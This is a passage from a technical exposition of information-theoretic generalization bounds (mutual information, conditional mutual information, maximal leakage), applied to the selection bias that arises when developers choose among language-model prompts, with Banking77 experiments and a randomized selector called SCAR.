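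Their bound on the average absolute gap is σ√(2(I + ln 2)/n). It follows from the bias bound if we list every branch twice, once with its error and once with the sign of the error reversed, and let the selector take whichever version is positive. This extra choice adds at most ln 2 nats to the mutual information. For the two normal values, when someone reports the one farther from 0, the bound is 1.67. The true average is 1.13, and the best earlier bound was 1.92.

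Russo and Zou relate the information to the VC dimension d in a setting where the n inputs are fixed and only their labels are random. By the counting argument used earlier for regions, the chosen labelling carries at most d ln(en/d) nats about the labels in the data. For linear classifiers with 10 features and no constant term, d is 10. With 10,000 examples, the information is at most 79 nats and the gap is at most 0.063 on average. The actual information can be much lower, for example if training nearly always ends with one of a few classifiers, even though the VC dimension is the same.

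For the case where the inputs are also random, Xu and Raginsky analyse an algorithm that splits the examples in half. It uses the first half's inputs to reduce the class to a finite list, with one classifier for each possible labelling of those inputs. It then uses the second half to choose from the list. In the same example, the choice carries at most 85 nats of information, and the gap on the second half is at most 0.092.

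### A single number can carry infinite information

Suppose the algorithm returns the smallest positive example in the training set as a threshold and classifies every number at or above it as positive. If the inputs are continuous, each further decimal place of the threshold reveals about ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats more about the data, so the exact threshold carries infinite information. Any deterministic rule that returns a continuous function of continuous data has the same problem, even if it only computes an average. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) points out that the bound is then vacuous.

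Yet this algorithm hardly overfits. It misclassifies a new input only if that input is positive and smaller than every positive training example, which happens with probability at most 1/(n + 1).

Rounding the output to a finite grid makes its mutual information with the examples finite. Xu and Raginsky consider a vector of d parameters with length at most B, and a grid that has a point within 1/√n of every such vector. The grid needs at most (2B√(dn))^d points. With 10 parameters, B = 1 and 10,000 examples, the rounded output carries at most 64.5 nats of information about the examples, and the gap is at most 0.057. The guarantee applies to the rounded predictor, which may have a higher loss than the original.

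Bassily and colleagues proved that an algorithm cannot keep the information bounded if it always returns a threshold that makes no training errors. With N possible inputs, some distribution makes the information at least of order (ln ln N)/n², even if the algorithm randomises. This lower bound grows extremely slowly with N, since squaring N adds only a constant to ln ln N, but it has no upper limit. They leave open whether an algorithm could do better by making some training errors or by returning something other than a threshold.

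One remedy is to measure the information about each training example separately. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) gives a bound that averages σ√(2 I(T; Z_j)) over the training examples Z_j. The mean of 10,000 independent normal values carries infinite information about the whole sample, but only about 0.00005 nats about any single value, because the mean also depends on the other 9,999.

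### Recognising the training examples

Another remedy is to ask how well someone could recognise the training examples instead of how well they could reconstruct them. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, imagine 2n independent examples arranged in n pairs. A fair coin toss for each pair decides which member goes into the training set. The *conditional mutual information* (CMI) is the information that the algorithm's output gives about the coin tosses to someone who already knows all 2n examples:

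CMI = I(T; C | Z),

where C is the list of coin tosses and Z the list of paired examples. Each toss contains ln 2 nats, so the CMI is never more than n ln 2. An output that gives away k training examples and nothing else has a CMI of k ln 2, however many decimal places each example has.

For losses between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou proved that the average gap is at most √(2 CMI/n). If the training loss is zero, the expected loss on a new example is at most 3 CMI/n. The threshold algorithm returns one of the 2n examples, so its CMI is at most ln(2n), or 9.9 nats when n is 10,000. The two bounds are then 0.045 and 0.003. The true expected error is at most 0.0001, so even the second bound is loose, but still small enough to be useful.

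For every class of VC dimension d, there is an algorithm that minimises the training error and has a CMI of at most d ln n + 2. Other algorithms that minimise the training error can exceed this limit, because when several predictors fit equally well, an algorithm could use its choice among them to encode the whole training set.

CMI is still an average, so it has the same weakness with rare failures as ordinary mutual information. An algorithm that memorises its data with probability p and otherwise ignores them has a CMI of about pn. CMI therefore cannot guarantee a failure probability below CMI/n. Also, when each analysis in a series depends on the results of earlier ones, the CMI of the whole series can exceed the sum of the individual CMIs.

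*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) discusses stochastic convex optimisation problems where bounds based on mutual information and on CMI both fail. In these problems, an algorithm fits parameters by minimising an average of convex losses. In some of them, the number of parameters grows at least as fast as n⁴ ln n. The proposed fix projects the parameters at random onto a lower-dimensional space, compresses the result, and adds a term for the distortion this causes. The new bound is meaningful for the same problems.

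### Comparing 64 prompts on 64 queries

People who write prompts for language models usually choose from a short list, so infinite mutual information is rarely a problem. They score each prompt on the same examples, deploy the best one and report its score. Li and Long (2026), in *The Price of Choosing Examples*, call the resulting bias in that score *context overfitting*.

In their analysis the selector T is a *transcript*, a record of every choice that depended on the scoring data D. It includes which prompt won and which k examples counted towards its score. They compare two joint laws of T and D. Under the *real law*, the developer reads D and produces T. Under the *ghost law*, T has the same distribution as before but comes with an independent copy of D. The k losses are then fresh draws, and for losses between 0 and 1 their average is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most 1/(2√k). The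 change of measure from the ghost law to the real one gives

|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ √(I(T; D)/(2k)).

A choice among 64 prompts carries at most ln 64 ≈ 4.16 nats of information. With 64 scored queries, the bound is √(4.16/128) ≈ 0.18, so on average the winner's reported error rate is at most 18 percentage points too low.

Only the scored examples count towards k, and related examples count for less than independent ones. If the 64 examples are passages from 16 independent documents, four from each, the effective sample size is 16 and the bound doubles to 0.36.

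Li and Long also proved that the rate √(I/k) is the best possible. Their example has about e^κ prompts, where κ is the limit on the information. Each prompt is wrong half the time, independently of the others, and the developer picks the one with the fewest errors on the scored examples. The expected gap is at least 0.017√(κ/k) for any κ between 1 and k/16, however many examples are unscored. If κ and k both grow, κ faster than ln k but slower than k, the ratio of the expected gap to the upper bound approaches 1. In simulations with k = 64 and between 2 and 1,024 such prompts, the gap was 48 to 86 per cent of the bound.

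### When the selector also picks the examples

The bound becomes useless if the developer can choose which examples count toward the score. Suppose a single prompt is wrong on 98 per cent of queries. Out of 6,400 queries, it gets about 128 right. If the developer reports its score on only 64 of those 128, the reported error rate is zero.

Li and Long use this construction to show that no correction can work if it depends only on the number of examples available, n, the number scored, k, and the confidence level. Any such correction must be at least 1 − 2k/n, which here is 0.98. The information bound accounts for this problem because a choice of 64 examples from 6,400 can carry up to 355 nats of information, which gives a bound of 1.67, more than the largest possible error.

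A developer can make the same mistake less obviously by using the scoring data to narrow a long list of prompts, then treating the shortlist as if it had been fixed in advance. In one simulation, the shortlist contained only the winner. A correction that ignored the narrowing was meant to cover the true error in 95 per cent of trials, but it did so in 57 per cent of trials with 64 prompts and in only one of 4,000 trials with 1,024 prompts. A correction that accounted for the narrowing covered the true error in at least 99 per cent of trials.

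### A guarantee for one run

A developer who deploys one prompt wants to know how wrong its score might be in that one run, not on average. As with confidence intervals, mutual information can be low even when rare runs have large errors. If the developer picks the highest-scoring of 64 equally good prompts with probability 0.05 and otherwise picks at random, the mutual information between the choice and the scores is only 0.044 nats, but one run in twenty has the full bias of picking the highest score.

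*Maximal leakage* does not average such runs away. For a finite list of possible transcripts it is

L = ln Σ_t max_x P(T = t | D = x),

where x ranges over the possible data sets. In the example L is 1.42 nats, about 32 times the mutual information. The quantity e^L is the largest factor by which seeing T can improve anyone's chance of guessing some function of the data.

To see how this bounds the risk in a single run, let E_t be the set of data sets on which transcript t has an unacceptable gap. Then

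P(D ∈ E_T) ≤ Σ_t max_x P(T = t | D = x) P(D ∈ E_t) ≤ e^L max_t P(D ∈ E_t).

For a fixed transcript, the probability of a gap above ε is at most exp(−2kε²). Setting e^L exp(−2kε²) equal to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ_T − φ_T ≤ √((L + ln(1/δ))/(2k)).

For a fixed list of M prompts, the leakage L is at most ln M. With 64 prompts, 64 queries and 95 per cent confidence, the correction is 0.236. A Bonferroni correction for 64 prompts gives the same figure, but the leakage version also covers searches that have no simple list of prompts. Li and Long also tried approximate max-information, which gave a larger correction because a rare transcript can have a very large log-ratio, and the method must set aside some probability for such cases.

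The information bound of ln M is valid only if the developer wrote the prompts before reading the scoring data. In a small test with GPT-5.2, Li and Long prepared four prompts that contained 0, 2, 4 or 8 of the eight validation examples as demonstrations. As the number of copied examples rose, accuracy on the validation set climbed to 100 per cent and accuracy on new examples fell to zero. A bound of ln 4 would give a correction of only 0.52, about half the actual gap between the two accuracies. The transcript has to include the copied examples, which can carry far more information than the choice among four prompts.

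### Banking queries

Li and Long tested the bounds on Banking77, a data set of customer queries to an online bank, each labelled with one of 77 intents. They built 64 prompts by combining four instruction templates, four rules for retrieving demonstrations and four layouts. The demonstrations came from a separate set of 2,000 labelled queries. Two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, answered every query with every prompt.

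Each trial drew between 2 and 64 of the prompts and between 16 and 256 validation queries, and selected the prompt with the fewest errors. Li and Long compared the selected prompt's score with its error rate on separate queries, 1,024 for Qwen and 512 for GPT-4.1-mini. They ran 12,000 trials per model. In all 24,000 trials, the gap between the two stayed within the 95 per cent correction, and in the closest case it was 95 per cent of the correction. These trials are weaker evidence than 24,000 independent trials would be, because all the trials for a model drew on the same 256 validation queries. The smallest margin between the gap and the correction was also only about as large as the standard error of the estimated true error rates.

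The corrections were much larger than necessary. With 64 prompts and 64 queries, the average gap was 0.023 for Qwen and 0.028 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with the bound of 0.18. The 95th percentiles were 0.071 and 0.074, compared with 0.236. Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same queries, which reduces the winner's curse, as the shared calibration fault did earlier. The prompts also varied in quality, with true error rates on Qwen from 0.092 to 0.366, so many had little chance of winning.

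### Choosing at random among good candidates

Always picking the top score gives ln M nats of mutual information between the scores and the choice, even if a dozen candidates are nearly tied. Russo and Zou suggest picking candidate i with probability proportional to exp(βφ_i), where larger values are better. (Their printed formula has a minus sign, which would favour small values.) This *Gibbs distribution* is the most random rule that achieves a given average value, and β determines how strongly it favours high scores. Xu and Raginsky derive the same form by minimising the training loss plus a penalty on mutual information.

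Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 real signals of equal strength among 100,000 estimates with true mean 0. They compared reporting the 100 largest values with reporting 100 draws from the Gibbs distribution with β = 2. When the signals had a true mean of 1, both methods mostly reported noise. When it was 4 or more, both reported almost only real signals, and the Gibbs draws had less bias. Between 1 and 4, the Gibbs draws were less biased but less accurate. In a separate calculation for a true mean of 2, assuming estimates with standard deviation 1, about 72 per cent of the 100 largest values are real signals, with an average bias of 2.4. The first Gibbs draw has a bias of about 2, but only a 35 per cent chance of being a real signal.

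For prompts the loss of accuracy was much smaller. Li and Long's selector, *stability-constrained adaptive randomization* (SCAR), gives each prompt a probability proportional to exp(−λφ_i), where φ_i is its error rate on the k queries. Let Q be these probabilities and U the uniform distribution over the prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ,

E_Q[μ] ≤ E_Q[φ] + (D(Q‖U) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8k),

where E_Q averages over the prompts with the probabilities Q. The developer must fix λ beforehand, and Li and Long use √(8k(ln M + ln(1/δ))). With 64 prompts and 64 queries this is 60.5, so each additional mistake multiplies a prompt's probability by about 0.39.

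On Qwen, the divergence D(Q‖U) then averaged 1.34 nats, compared with 4.16 for always taking the winner. This lowers the correction from 0.236 to 0.190. The average score is slightly worse, at 0.102 instead of 0.088, but the guaranteed error rate still falls from 0.324 to 0.292. The table gives each method's guaranteed error rate at 95 per cent confidence, averaged over 50 draws of the validation queries.

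| Queries scored | Qwen, best of 64 | Qwen, SCAR | GPT-4.1-mini, best of 64 | GPT-4.1-mini, SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.532 | 0.455 | 0.542 | 0.455 |
| 32 | 0.413 | 0.363 | 0.402 | 0.351 |
| 64 | 0.324 | 0.292 | 0.326 | 0.296 |
| 128 | 0.251 | 0.232 | 0.257 | 0.239 |
| 256 | 0.212 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.204 |

Without any demonstrations, the error rates were 0.373 for Qwen and 0.282 for GPT-4.1-mini. With 128 queries, SCAR guaranteed a lower error rate than this for GPT-4.1-mini in 99 per cent of draws, compared with 89 per cent for the best of 64. SCAR's error rate on new queries was within 0.01 of that of the best of 64. The guarantee applies to a system that draws a new prompt for every query, so a developer who draws one prompt and keeps it doesn't get the same guarantee.

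These corrections treat every prompt's loss as if it could vary as much as a coin toss. Li and Long also tried a version that penalises prompts whose losses vary a lot between examples. In a simulated library, 50 prompts had an average loss of about 0.30 that hardly varied, and 150 had an average of about 0.45, with a loss of either 0 or 1 on each example. With 32 examples, choosing the prompt with the lowest score picked one of the worse prompts in 97 per cent of trials, compared with 0.9 per cent with the penalty. The guaranteed loss was still higher with the penalty, at 0.620 against 0.569, and became lower only from 64 examples on.

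A developer can also avoid selection bias by choosing the prompt on some queries and scoring it on others. With 128 queries split evenly, the score needs a correction of √(ln 20/128) ≈ 0.153 for 95 per cent confidence. Using all 128 for both purposes requires a correction of 0.167 for the best of 64 prompts and about 0.137 for SCAR on Qwen. With more than 20 prompts, an even split needs a smaller correction at this confidence level than using all the queries both to pick the highest-scoring prompt and to score it, but it leaves only half the queries for choosing.
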